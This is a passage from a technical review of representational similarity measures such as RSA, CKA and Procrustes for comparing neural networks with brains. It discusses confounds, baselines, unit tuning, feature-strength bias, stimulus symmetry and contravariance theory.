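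Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023). An ordinary confound is a feature that goes along with a category, such as a blue background in photographs of ships. A second-order confound also requires the distances between categories to agree, so that categories close on one feature are close on the other.

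A simple demonstration uses points on a plane. One system measures similarity by the distance between two points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first stimulus set, the points form two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity matrices correlate strongly. In the second set, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1. The first system separates these clusters and the second does not, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed.

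### Planting a confound in photographs

Dujmović and colleagues then planted a confound in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, by adding one pixel to every image at a location that indicated its category. They used optimisation to choose the ten locations so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between categories in a normally trained network. Networks trained on the marked images classified them perfectly but fell almost to chance without the pixel, so they relied almost entirely on it. On marked images, these networks' RSA scores with the normal network were nearly as high as the score between two normal networks. Scores were much lower when the distances between pixel locations were unrelated to the normal network's distances or reversed them.

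The next experiment replaced the normal network with recordings from macaque IT. The stimuli were 3,200 images in eight categories, and the mark was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Networks that relied on the patch matched IT as closely as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. An earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two types of network in how well they matched IT ($t(23)=0.89$, $p=0.384$).

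In these experiments, the researchers had copied the target's geometry into the locations of the marks, a match that would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a real dataset. In a final experiment, which used images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand without copying the target's geometry. They put animate categories near one another and faces nearer to each other than to bodies. On 92 test images, networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as normal networks did ($t(28)=0.46$, $p=0.647$), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any feature that follows the same category hierarchy could therefore produce a similar score. Colour and texture may well do so, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in many respects.

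But the monkeys in the brain experiments had seen the images without patches, and the patch-trained networks scored poorly on those images. An ordinary study, which shows both systems the same images, would have revealed the networks' reliance on patches. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show only that an unrelated feature can reproduce IT's geometry, not that one has done so in published work.

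### Replies from defenders of RSA

The features behind a shared geometry matter because identical geometries can stand for different things, as with the rings of hues and compass headings. Fodor and Lepore made the same point against Churchland when they argued that dogs could occupy the same position for a person who thinks of their size and speed as for one who thinks of their usefulness and furriness. This is a problem for the view that representation is "representation of similarities", as Edelman put it, because systems with the same geometry would then represent the items alike by definition. Even someone interested only in geometry has to explain why two systems share it for one set of images and not for another.

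A more modest defence, which Dujmović and colleagues attribute to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, is the readout argument that a downstream region can ignore how neurons divide up the information. Dujmović and colleagues accept this but object that geometry also leaves out which property of the stimulus the neurons respond to, which is often what a neuroscientist wants to know.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* also offers a statistical defence, which treats the stimuli, as well as the people, as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to the population from which the stimuli came. This guards against a match that arises by chance from the particular 92 images used. It does not help if shape and gloss are correlated throughout that population, because adding more photographs would only strengthen the evidence for the misleading match.

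The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Dujmović and colleagues criticize inferences about mechanism, not RSA itself, and they note that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometries. A high RSA score is good evidence of similar geometries, but much weaker evidence that a network and a brain use the same features, unless the researcher has ruled out the obvious alternatives.

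### Similarity inherited from the input

The input is the most obvious alternative explanation for a match. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will produce nearly identical activity in the early layers of almost any network, trained or untrained.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, then compared their first layers on 20 photographs. The random networks had a linear CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar images.

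Their correction subtracts the part of each network's similarity matrix that the input explains. If $K^0$ holds the similarities between the raw inputs and $K$ holds those in a network layer, the corrected matrix is

$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(K^0_{ij}\right)^2}$$

The same calculation works for RSA, with squared distances in place of similarities. The table gives an invented example with three images and two networks.

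| Pair of images | Input | Network A | Network B | A corrected | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 11 | 13 | −1 | 1 |

Both networks mostly multiply the input distances by 4, so $\hat\alpha$ is 4 for each. They rank the three pairs identically and have an RSA score of 1. They depart from this scaling in exactly opposite ways, so the corrected score is −1.

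For CKA, the subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no set of points could produce, so Cui and colleagues also remove those eigenvalues. Deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the two random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, whereas CKA without the correction was higher for the random pair.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. For each of eight successive blocks of layers, they counted how many of the 50 similarity scores exceeded the range typical of noisy random networks. Correcting CKA raised this count from zero to 50 in the fourth block. Averaged over the blocks, correction raised the share of scores above that range from 24 to 50 per cent for CKA and from 2 to 25 per cent for RSA. In the last two blocks, none of the measures could be used to distinguish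 the trained networks from random ones.

The correction assumes that input similarity affects a layer's similarities linearly and adds to other effects. Cui and colleagues found that allowing curved relationships barely improved the fit, though it helped slightly in deep layers. The correction also removes only the kind of similarity that the researcher puts into $K^0$. Pixel distances may reflect little of the difference in gloss between images, for example, so a match caused by gloss could survive.

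Subtraction can also remove real agreement. If a network and V1 both keep visually similar images close together, they share that property even if a random network has it too. The corrected score therefore measures only agreement beyond what the pixels explain. The practical benefit of the correction also varied. When Cui and colleagues adapted a language model to different languages, ordinary CKA correlated at −0.36 with how similar each language was to English, and corrected CKA correlated at 0.92. But when they used similarity between image networks to predict similarity in accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

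### A comparison with a known answer

Researchers can score untrained networks and simple features alongside the models of interest, instead of subtracting the input's contribution. Khaous and Wisniewski did this in October 2026 for speech, where the correct geometry is known from acoustics. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, and researchers can measure them from the sound without using any of the models under test. The study compared the distances between vowels on this plane with those in 27 representations, across fifteen languages.

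| Representations | Number | Median RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, no learning | 3 | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs | 4 | 0.84 |
| Four raw resonances | 1 | 0.76 |
| Untrained speech networks | 9 | 0.50 |
| Image model given pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.90 does not by itself show that training succeeded, because simple spectral features score within 0.05 of it and an untrained network scores more than half as high. Even an image model never trained on sound scores 0.33, so zero is a poor baseline for this task.

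RSA, CKA and Procrustes gave broadly similar results. Their rankings of the 27 representations correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and the speech models ranked above spectral features under all three.

The choice of vowels mattered more. The English data have 28 vowel categories, and Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of them at random. One speech model's lead over one set of spectral features averaged 0.0545, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two draws. Using more vowels made the lead more stable but hardly changed its average size. In Polish, the spectral features led by 0.047, but discarding recordings of vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced this lead to 0.002.

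Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Coarse categories therefore make weak models look better. Similarly, broad groups such as animals and tools gave networks a fair correlation with human judgements without any agreement on individual objects.

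The paper's title claims that what one compares matters more than how one compares it. This is true of the size of the lead but only partly true of the ranking. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, rankings from two draws of 14 English vowels correlated at 0.84, whereas rankings from RSA and Procrustes on English correlated at 0.64. With draws of five vowels, the correlation between draws fell to 0.31. So the choice of items changes the ranking more than the choice of measure does only when there are few items. The results on vowel selection and merging also come from English alone.

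Simple controls can be just as informative in vision. Khaous and Wisniewski tested three trained image models on dSprites, a set of computer-generated shapes whose true geometry is known exactly. When they read every model at the same relative depth, raw pixels scored 0.693 and the best trained model scored 0.605. When they used each model's best layer instead, one of the three scored 0.731, higher than the pixels, but that advantage comes partly from searching over layers.

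### When there are only ten distances

Small sets of items also limit how finely a rank correlation can distinguish models. With $k$ categories there are $m=k(k-1)/2$ distances. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of distance $i$. The smallest possible departure from perfect agreement swaps two neighbouring ranks, which makes two of the differences 1 and the sum 2. The sum is always even, so scores can move only in steps of $12/(m(m^2-1))$.

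| Categories | Distances | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0013 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.00004 |

The first row shows why one swap cut the RSA score of the cup, face and house from 1 to 0.5. Spanish has five vowels, which give ten distances, and four of the models Khaous and Wisniewski tested had exactly the same score for Spanish. The estimated noise ceiling for Spanish was exactly 1, which only means that both halves of the data ranked the ten distances in the same order.

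Chance variation is probably a bigger problem than the step size. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of ten independent numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a difference of several steps can easily arise by chance. A permutation test doesn't help much, because five items have only 120 possible orders and the p-value cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008.

### Length, position and time in language data

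Sentences differ in ways that have little to do with their meaning but may affect both a brain and a language model. A longer sentence takes longer to read and gives a model more words to process. A sentence late in a passage has more context before it. If both systems place long sentences near other long ones, or late sentences near other late ones, the distances in the two systems will correlate even if they interpret the sentences differently.

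The timing of stimuli is another confound. fMRI signals change slowly, so responses recorded close together tend to be alike. Neighbouring sentences in a story also tend to share a topic. This autocorrelation can inflate RSA scores. It can also inflate linear predictivity when researchers split sentences at random, because the training data then include the immediate neighbours of the test sentences. Keeping whole passages or stories together when splitting the data reduces the problem.

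Repeated words are enough to produce a positive score. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) measured how well models linearly predict fMRI data from 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. A baseline that gave each word a fixed list of random numbers predicted brain activity better than chance, with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most responsive voxels. An untrained recurrent network did equally well. Pasquiou and colleagues explain that these models capture the similarity between brain responses to different occurrences of the same word.

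In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (November 2026), Parra cites work by Feghhi and colleagues as evidence that surface properties of the stimuli add predictive power, and tests what training contributes beyond them. Parra trained 25 small language models with the same design on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code or machine code, and used three models with random weights as controls. The controls processed the same text as the trained models, so length, position and repeated words could raise their scores too. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured responses in two fMRI datasets.

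| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute, 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |

Untrained models reached about half the English-trained models' score on the first dataset and 84 per cent of it on the second. Training on code added almost nothing to the untrained models' score. The English-trained models' lead over the code-trained models was statistically significant in both datasets. Their lead over the untrained models was similar but not significant after correction for multiple tests, probably because there were only three untrained models. In two other datasets, the English-trained models had no significant advantage over the code-trained models.

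Exposure to the words does not seem to explain why the English models scored higher. The Python data contained 98 per cent of the different words in the Pereira sentences and the machine code only 1 per cent, yet models trained on either stayed near the random level. Replacing every content word in the English stories with a made-up word before training left the score about the same (0.115 instead of 0.107).

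Parra also ran RSA, which does not fit a map but can still reflect whatever dominates both distance matrices. If sentence length caused most of the variation in a model's activity, the first principal component would mainly separate long sentences from short ones, and the distances would mostly reflect length. Parra removed the leading components and recalculated the distances from the rest. The English models still led on the Pereira sentences.

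This makes it less likely that one or two dominant properties produced the result. But the test would miss a confound spread over many weaker components, and removing a strong component can remove information about meaning as well as length. The match was also weak to begin with, peaking at 0.14 for English and at no more than 0.07 for any kind of code. On two other datasets, the machine-code models had the highest RSA scores.

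### Stimuli that separate the explanations

The direct remedy for a second-order confound is to vary the features independently. In the example of shape and gloss, this means adding matte balls and glossy boxes. With one object of each of the four kinds, the correlation between the two systems' distances falls from 1 to −0.5. It is negative because any two objects that match in shape must differ in gloss. The correlation approaches zero as more objects of each kind are added. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used stimuli of this type for RSA between networks, taking ten images for each combination of features from a set of 100,000 in which the features were uncorrelated.

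Natural photographs have too many features to cross in this way, so researchers have to choose which rival explanations to test. A later abstract by Dujmović and colleagues, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, calls for studies that manipulate images to remove specific confounds. Their 2023 paper also recommends "controversial stimuli", images chosen because competing models make different predictions about them. If a shape model and a texture model place an image of a cat with an elephant's skin near different neighbours, the brain's response to that image is more informative than its responses to many images of ordinary cats.

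Another approach is to work out the distances between stimuli that each hypothesis predicts, such as distances based on brightness alone, and compare each set with the distances measured in the brain. Repeating a comparison on a very different set of images takes less work. If the score falls sharply, the original match depended on the stimuli.

When researchers cannot redesign the stimuli, as with a film or an audiobook, they can sometimes redesign the test. Toneva, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain*, consider two brain areas, one sensitive to grammatical complexity and the other to abstract meaning. A rich language model may predict both areas well because it contains both kinds of information. Toneva and colleagues therefore fit the prediction to the first area and test it on the second:

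$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat Y_1, Y_2)$$

Here $\hat Y_1$ is the first area's predicted response to held-out stimuli, and $Y_2$ is the second area's measured response to them. If the model predicts each area well but this correlation is low, the areas respond differently to at least some of the properties in the model. To look for differences that the model misses, Toneva and colleagues remove the part of one area's activity that can be predicted from the other's, then check whether the remainder is consistent across people.

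Well-designed stimuli can still produce a misleadingly low score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks on features of varying difficulty and found that simple features can dominate the geometry. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Symmetry in the stimuli can have a similar effect. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetric inputs allow functionally equivalent codes to have different similarity matrices, and that a network's matrix can drift during training as it moves between such codes. If a score falls when the features vary independently, the researcher should check how strongly each feature drives each system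 before concluding that the systems use different features.

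## Whether the same geometry means the same computation

Even with well-chosen stimuli, a similarity score describes only how a system arranges its items, while researchers usually want to know how the system computes. Two systems can arrange items alike even though their units are organised differently, or perform the same task with different arrangements. Researchers have built small networks that show each kind of mismatch. According to one mathematical theory, most of these differences are no longer possible if the task is hard enough.

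### Clustering the units of a digit classifier

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether changing how a network's units were organised also changed the standard scores. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied the 800 units just before the output. Half of the networks were trained with an extra penalty that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike and units with different preferred digits to respond differently. Units in the penalised networks became specialists, while those in the ordinary networks gave graded responses to several digits.

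To measure this change, Bertram and colleagues treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images, whereas RSA would treat each image as a point whose coordinates are the units' responses to it. Two units therefore lie close together if the same images drive them. The units formed a continuous cloud in the ordinary networks but clusters in the penalised ones.

In the earlier example of a cup, a face and a house, the rotation changed the distance between the two units but none of the distances between items. Before the rotation, the units' responses to the three items were (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which are 5 apart. After it, they were (0, 2.12, −2.83) and (0, 2.12, 2.83), which are 5.66 apart.

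Bertram and colleagues compared the clouds with Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which the studies described earlier used to match items. Here the points are units, and only the mismatch left after the best pairing matters:

$$\mathrm{GW}_{\mathrm{sim}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{GW}(\text{cloud A},\,\text{cloud B})}{\mathrm{GW}_{\max}}$$

The denominator is the mismatch with a cloud whose units are all at almost the same point, so a similarity of 1 means the two clouds have the same shape. The table shows the average similarity of ordinary and clustered networks to ordinary ones, across 20 networks of each kind.

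| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units (GW) | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. By the first three measures, a clustered network resembled an ordinary one as closely as two ordinary ones resembled each other. The rotation test with soft matching had shown that these measures are insensitive to tuning. In this experiment, training produced the difference in tuning, and the networks still classified about 98 per cent of digits correctly.

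The geometry depended partly on the penalty. When Bertram and colleagues made the penalty five times stronger, the similarity of the units' organisation fell to 0.284 and RSA fell to 0.897. The choice of items probably helped keep the scores high. The items were 50 images of each digit, and both kinds of network had learned to separate the ten digits, so most distances would reflect whether two images showed the same digit. Items whose arrangement depends less on the task would be a better test.

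The sets of units used for different digits were also more separate in the clustered networks, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other. But a penalty that sorts units by preferred digit would probably produce something like this.

The blur test is more independent, because the penalty did not involve blurred images. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks and 28.2 per cent for the clustered ones. This difference was significant only when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the heaviest blur levels, not at any single level. The clustered networks were also slightly less accurate on clean images (98.3 per cent, compared with 98.6). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that networks with similar geometry can have differently tuned units, but weaker evidence that the difference in tuning matters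 for behaviour.

Bertram and colleagues also took samples of about 100 neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. Some samples were spread widely over the cloud of units, while others consisted of ten groups of similarly tuned neurons. Both kinds reproduced the full population's geometry well, with RSA scores in the retina of 0.89 for the spread samples and 0.95 for the grouped ones. This shows that a small part of a population can have nearly the same geometry as the whole. But the two kinds of sample differed less than these descriptions suggest, because the ten groups were placed as far apart as possible. In an artificial network trained to predict the responses of mouse neurons, grouping lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.75.

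Comparing clouds of units can also miss differences in what the units represent. Gromov-Wasserstein distance depends only on the shape of each cloud, so a network with ten clusters of units for digits could match one with ten clusters for letters. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked the measure against known circuit differences between a model and a brain.

### Strong features and weak features

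Geometry can also misrepresent which features a system computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks with 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both features perfectly, and both played the same role, since each determined one output.

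In the layer before the output, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for much more of the variance. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced the layer to its two largest principal components, the network could output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. It needed at least four components to perform above chance on the hard feature.

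A small calculation shows how this affects RSA. Four items cover every combination of two binary features, one easy and one hard. Networks A and B both represent the two features, but A separates items by 3 along the easy feature and by 1 along the hard one, and B does the reverse. Network C represents only the easy feature.

| The two items differ in | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
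| Hard feature only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy feature only | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both features | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 |

A and B represent the same features, and a linear fit from A to B would be perfect, but their RSA score with Pearson's correlation is −0.38. The score between A and C is above 0.99, although C lacks one of those features.

Several factors affect how strongly a network represents a feature. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap with the easier feature but didn't close it, so learning order is only part of the explanation. Lampinen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the number of ways a network can build a hard feature out of simpler parts. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent.

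The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. Standard convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape represented colour most strongly, and colour was the easiest to learn. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest to learn. In the networks with binary inputs, training with Adam, a popular optimiser, while randomly switching off units eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Researchers therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that easy features are always represented too strongly.

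A network and a brain region may compute the same features but represent them with different strengths, which lowers their similarity score. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that brains, like artificial networks, may represent simple features more strongly than complex ones. If so, a model could explain most of the variance in a brain region's activity and still miss the complex features that interest researchers most.

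### A ring of four units

The networks above differed in how strongly they represented each feature. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that geometry can differ even when two systems have the same number of units, with the same strength and the same shape of tuning. Their simplest example is a system that represents a direction, such as the orientation of an object on a turntable, with four units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit's response to a direction $\theta$ is

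$$h_i(\theta)=\max\left(0,\cos(\theta-\theta_i)\right),\qquad \theta_i=\varphi,\ \varphi+90^\circ,\ \varphi+180^\circ,\ \varphi+270^\circ$$

Here $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectifier, and changing the angle $\varphi$ rotates all four preferred directions together. The table gives the four units' responses to four directions for two values of $\varphi$.

| Direction shown | $\varphi=0^\circ$ | $\varphi=45^\circ$ |
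|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases by summing one vector per unit, each pointing in the unit's preferred direction with a length equal to its response. With $\varphi=45^\circ$ and a stimulus at 0 degrees, two vectors of length 0.71 point to 45 and 315 degrees, and their sum points to 0 degrees with length 1.

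The similarities between the stimuli do change. For $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product of two neighbouring stimuli is

$$\rho(\varphi)=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

This is 0 at $\varphi=0^\circ$ and rises to 0.5 at $45^\circ$. At $0^\circ$, all four stimuli are 1.41 apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. At $45^\circ$, neighbouring stimuli are 1 apart and opposite ones 1.41, like the corners of a square. The CKA between the two systems is 0.82. RSA gives no score because the distances at $0^\circ$ are all equal, which makes their correlation with any other set of distances undefined.

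Turning the preferred directions can change the similarities because the rectifier switches off different units for different stimuli. Without the rectifier, turning them would only rotate the responses and leave every similarity unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning the preferred directions preserves all the similarities only if it rotates or reflects the responses.

This only seems to contradict the argument that distances determine how well a readout can tell items apart. If noise is isotropic with standard deviation 0.5, the best readout confuses 0 and 90 degrees 8 per cent of the time when $\varphi=0^\circ$ and 16 per cent of the time when $\varphi=45^\circ$. The distances correctly reflect this difference for those two stimuli, but the second system separates 45 from 135 degrees as well as the first separates 0 from 90. Changing $\varphi$ only changes which directions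 the code discriminates best, and average performance is the same if all directions are equally common and equally important.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove this for any task that respects the symmetry, meaning that turning the stimulus either turns the correct answer by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. The result also holds with noise that depends on the stimulus only through the units' responses. A task removes the symmetry if it gives some directions a special role. For example, if an animal has to distinguish upright objects from tilted ones, it matters where the code discriminates best, so the difference in geometry affects function.

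The effect also shrinks when there are more units of the same tuning width. If the number of units $n$ is a multiple of four, the largest change in normalised similarity is

$$\Delta=\frac{2}{n}\tan\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. A brain region has far more neurons than that, but the effect may not be negligible there, because narrower tuning makes it larger again. Covering stimuli that vary in many ways at once would also take many more units.

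Training can also leave a large layer with only a few distinct units. In one simulation, 15 units gradually lined up along four directions, which kept turning as training continued. In others, a penalty on total activity silenced all but four units.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks that learned from images. They trained 1,000 networks to reproduce a single handwritten character at 180 orientations, and estimated where each network's preferred orientations had settled. Among networks with 15 active units, pairs whose preferred orientations differed more had lower CKA (a correlation of −0.91). CKA was unrelated to how accurately the networks reproduced the character.

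A set of images that shows a character at every orientation equally often is much more symmetrical than a set of ordinary photographs. People usually see faces and buildings upright, and work cited by Lampinen and colleagues found that early visual cortex favours horizontal and vertical orientations. The problem is therefore most serious for experiments with artificial stimuli, such as gratings or rotated objects, where the experimenter has made every direction equivalent.

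### When a hard task should force the units to match

All these examples use easy tasks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi argue that networks have less freedom to differ as tasks become harder. Cao and Yamins had informally proposed this contravariance principle in 2024, reasoning that fewer networks of a given size can solve a more demanding task, so those that do are more alike. Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems about two kinds of agreement. Weak alignment means that a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's responses into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match, apart from their scale.

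The first theorem is that weak alignment on both sides of a nonlinear step can force strong alignment. For a rectifier, the proof depends on where the units' responses bend. A rectified unit's response is flat while its input is negative and rises once the input is positive, so it bends where the input is zero. If the next layer uses that unit, its own response also bends there. A linear map can stretch or mix responses, but it cannot remove a bend or move it to other stimuli. If a linear map relates two networks' responses both before and after the rectifier, their bends must fall at the same stimuli, which requires matching units.

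The argument covers only units whose bends affect the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a layer as $m$, the smallest number of such units with which the network can solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has $d$ units, then

$$\text{share of matching units}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

The theorem guarantees that at least 80 per cent of a layer's 100 units match if a task requires 80 of them, but only 10 per cent if it requires 10.

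The ring shows what happens when a task requires none. Its units come in opposite pairs, and the readout subtracts one member of each pair from the other. Since

$$\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)=t$$

the bends cancel, and the readout is a purely linear function of the stimulus. The two versions of the ring agree linearly before the rectifier and agree exactly at the output, yet their units do not match. This is compatible with the theorem, because a network without any rectifiers could do the same job.

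The digit classifiers are also a poor test of the theory. Recognising handwritten digits is easy for a modern network, and the task may need far fewer than 800 units. Under the theory, forcing units into clusters should become difficult or reduce accuracy when a task needs nearly every unit. Bertram and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for deeper networks or other training objectives.

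A second theorem extends the match backwards through a network. If two networks agree linearly at their last layer and neither has redundant units, their units must also match one layer earlier, and so on back towards the input, except in rare special cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between such artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

That conclusion depends on conditions that nobody has established for brains. Yamins and Nayebi name two as open questions. The first is whether real networks and brains are minimal in the required sense. They argue that large language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units are useful, and they speculate that evolution favours economical brains. The second is whether learning steers networks towards the rare cases in which the theorem fails.

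A third problem is that real systems agree only approximately. The version of the theorem that allows for error is

$$\text{share of approximately matching units}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d}$$

Here $e$ is the disagreement at the last layer, $\theta$ is how close a match must be to count, and $L_\ell$ is how much an error can grow going back through layer $\ell$. If errors could double at each layer, going back through five layers could multiply the squared error by 1,024. The guaranteed share might then be zero for a realistic disagreement. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated $L_\ell$ for actual networks.

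Similar accuracy is also a much weaker condition than agreement at the last layer. Two networks that each classify 98 per cent of images correctly can give different answers on the rest, or respond differently to blurred images. For any task that respects the ring's symmetry, rotating a network's code does not change its average error, but it may change which stimuli the network gets wrong. A hard symmetrical task could therefore have many equally accurate solutions with different units, and the theorem would not apply to them unless their outputs also agreed closely.

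The theory partly explains an awkward earlier result, that vision transformers have no preferred axes in the residual stream. It predicts preferred units only inside each transformer block, where the nonlinear steps take place.

### Copies, scales and a corrected RSA

Even when every unit matches, the theory does not guarantee a high RSA score. Suppose a network has four identical copies of the face unit instead of one, and the next layer gives each copy a quarter of the original weight. The output and the set of distinct units stay the same, but the distance from cup to face doubles from 3 to 6 because the squared differences add up over the copies. The RSA score with the original network falls to 0.5, as it did in the earlier example where the face unit responded twice as strongly.

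To describe this freedom, Yamins and Nayebi build on a decomposition by Theiss and colleagues. Let $f_j$ be the list of responses of unit $j$ to all the items. The table of inner products between items then splits into two sums:

$$K=\sum_j \gamma_j\, f_j f_j^\top+\sum_k \eta_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

The first sum contains the distinct units that the network's function requires. The function does not determine the weights $\gamma_j$, which depend on how large each unit's responses are and how many copies of it there are. The second sum contains redundant units $u_k$ whose effects on the next layer cancel or are zero. Raw RSA compares the whole of $K$, so differences in the weights or the redundant units can dominate the score.

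Yamins and Nayebi propose to remove these differences before the comparison, a step they call canonicalisation. The simpler of their two versions drops the redundant units, counts each set of copies once and gives the remaining $m$ units equal weight:

$$K_{\mathrm{canonical}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{f_j f_j^\top}{\lVert f_j\rVert^2}$$

In the example, the face unit and the house unit each count once, however many copies there are, so the two networks get a perfect score. The second version keeps some information about importance by giving more weight to a unit if the next layer relies on it heavily relative to the activity or connection strength used to produce it. Yamins and Nayebi prove that networks that meet the first theorem's conditions have a canonical RSA of 1, although the second version requires writing both networks in common coordinates first.

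Canonicalisation may remove differences that matter to the task. Without noise, four copies of a unit are no more useful than one. But if each copy has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the best readout confuses cup and face 6.7 per cent of the time with one copy and 0.1 per cent of the time with four. The larger distance with four copies correctly reflects this improvement. Canonicalisation is therefore suited to comparing which features two networks compute, while raw distances are better for assessing how reliably a later stage could read those features in a noisy brain.

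The correction is also hard to apply to brain data. The formula requires a list of the distinct units needed to compute the function, and recordings do not provide one. Two neurons with similar responses may be copies, or they may respond differently to stimuli outside the experiment, and a voxel combines signals from many neurons. Canonicalisation also cannot restore a type of neuron that the electrodes missed.

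Electrode placement can change the measured geometry. Neurons with similar tuning often lie close together, so electrodes in one patch of cortex record many near-copies of some features and miss others. In a simplified case from *Contravariance Theory*, a region has $K$ patches that contribute equally strong but unrelated patterns of similarity. Recording from only one patch then gives a score of $1/\sqrt K$ with the whole region, or 0.5 for four patches. Recording more neurons from the same patch would not help. A regression from a complete network could still predict the recorded neurons perfectly, since it would not have to predict the neurons that were missed.

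### What remains of the inference to mechanism

Defenders of geometric measures can reply that these examples test the measures for something they were never meant to detect. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA compares what readouts could extract. If a later stage could read the same things equally well from a clustered network and an ordinary one, the two should get the same score. Bertram and colleagues largely accept this. They write that nobody designed RSA or CKA to show that two systems use the same circuits, and that their own results limit the conclusions such scores can support but don't invalidate the scores.

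This is a good defence of the measures, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusions that researchers often want to draw, because the fact that a readout could exist is not evidence that the system has one. Lampinen and colleagues had to intervene to show that their networks used the features they had found. They estimated the direction in activity space that separated items with the hard feature from items without it, then pushed the network's activity along that direction. This reversed the network's answers about the hard feature and left its answers about the easy one unchanged, except when the push was extremely large.

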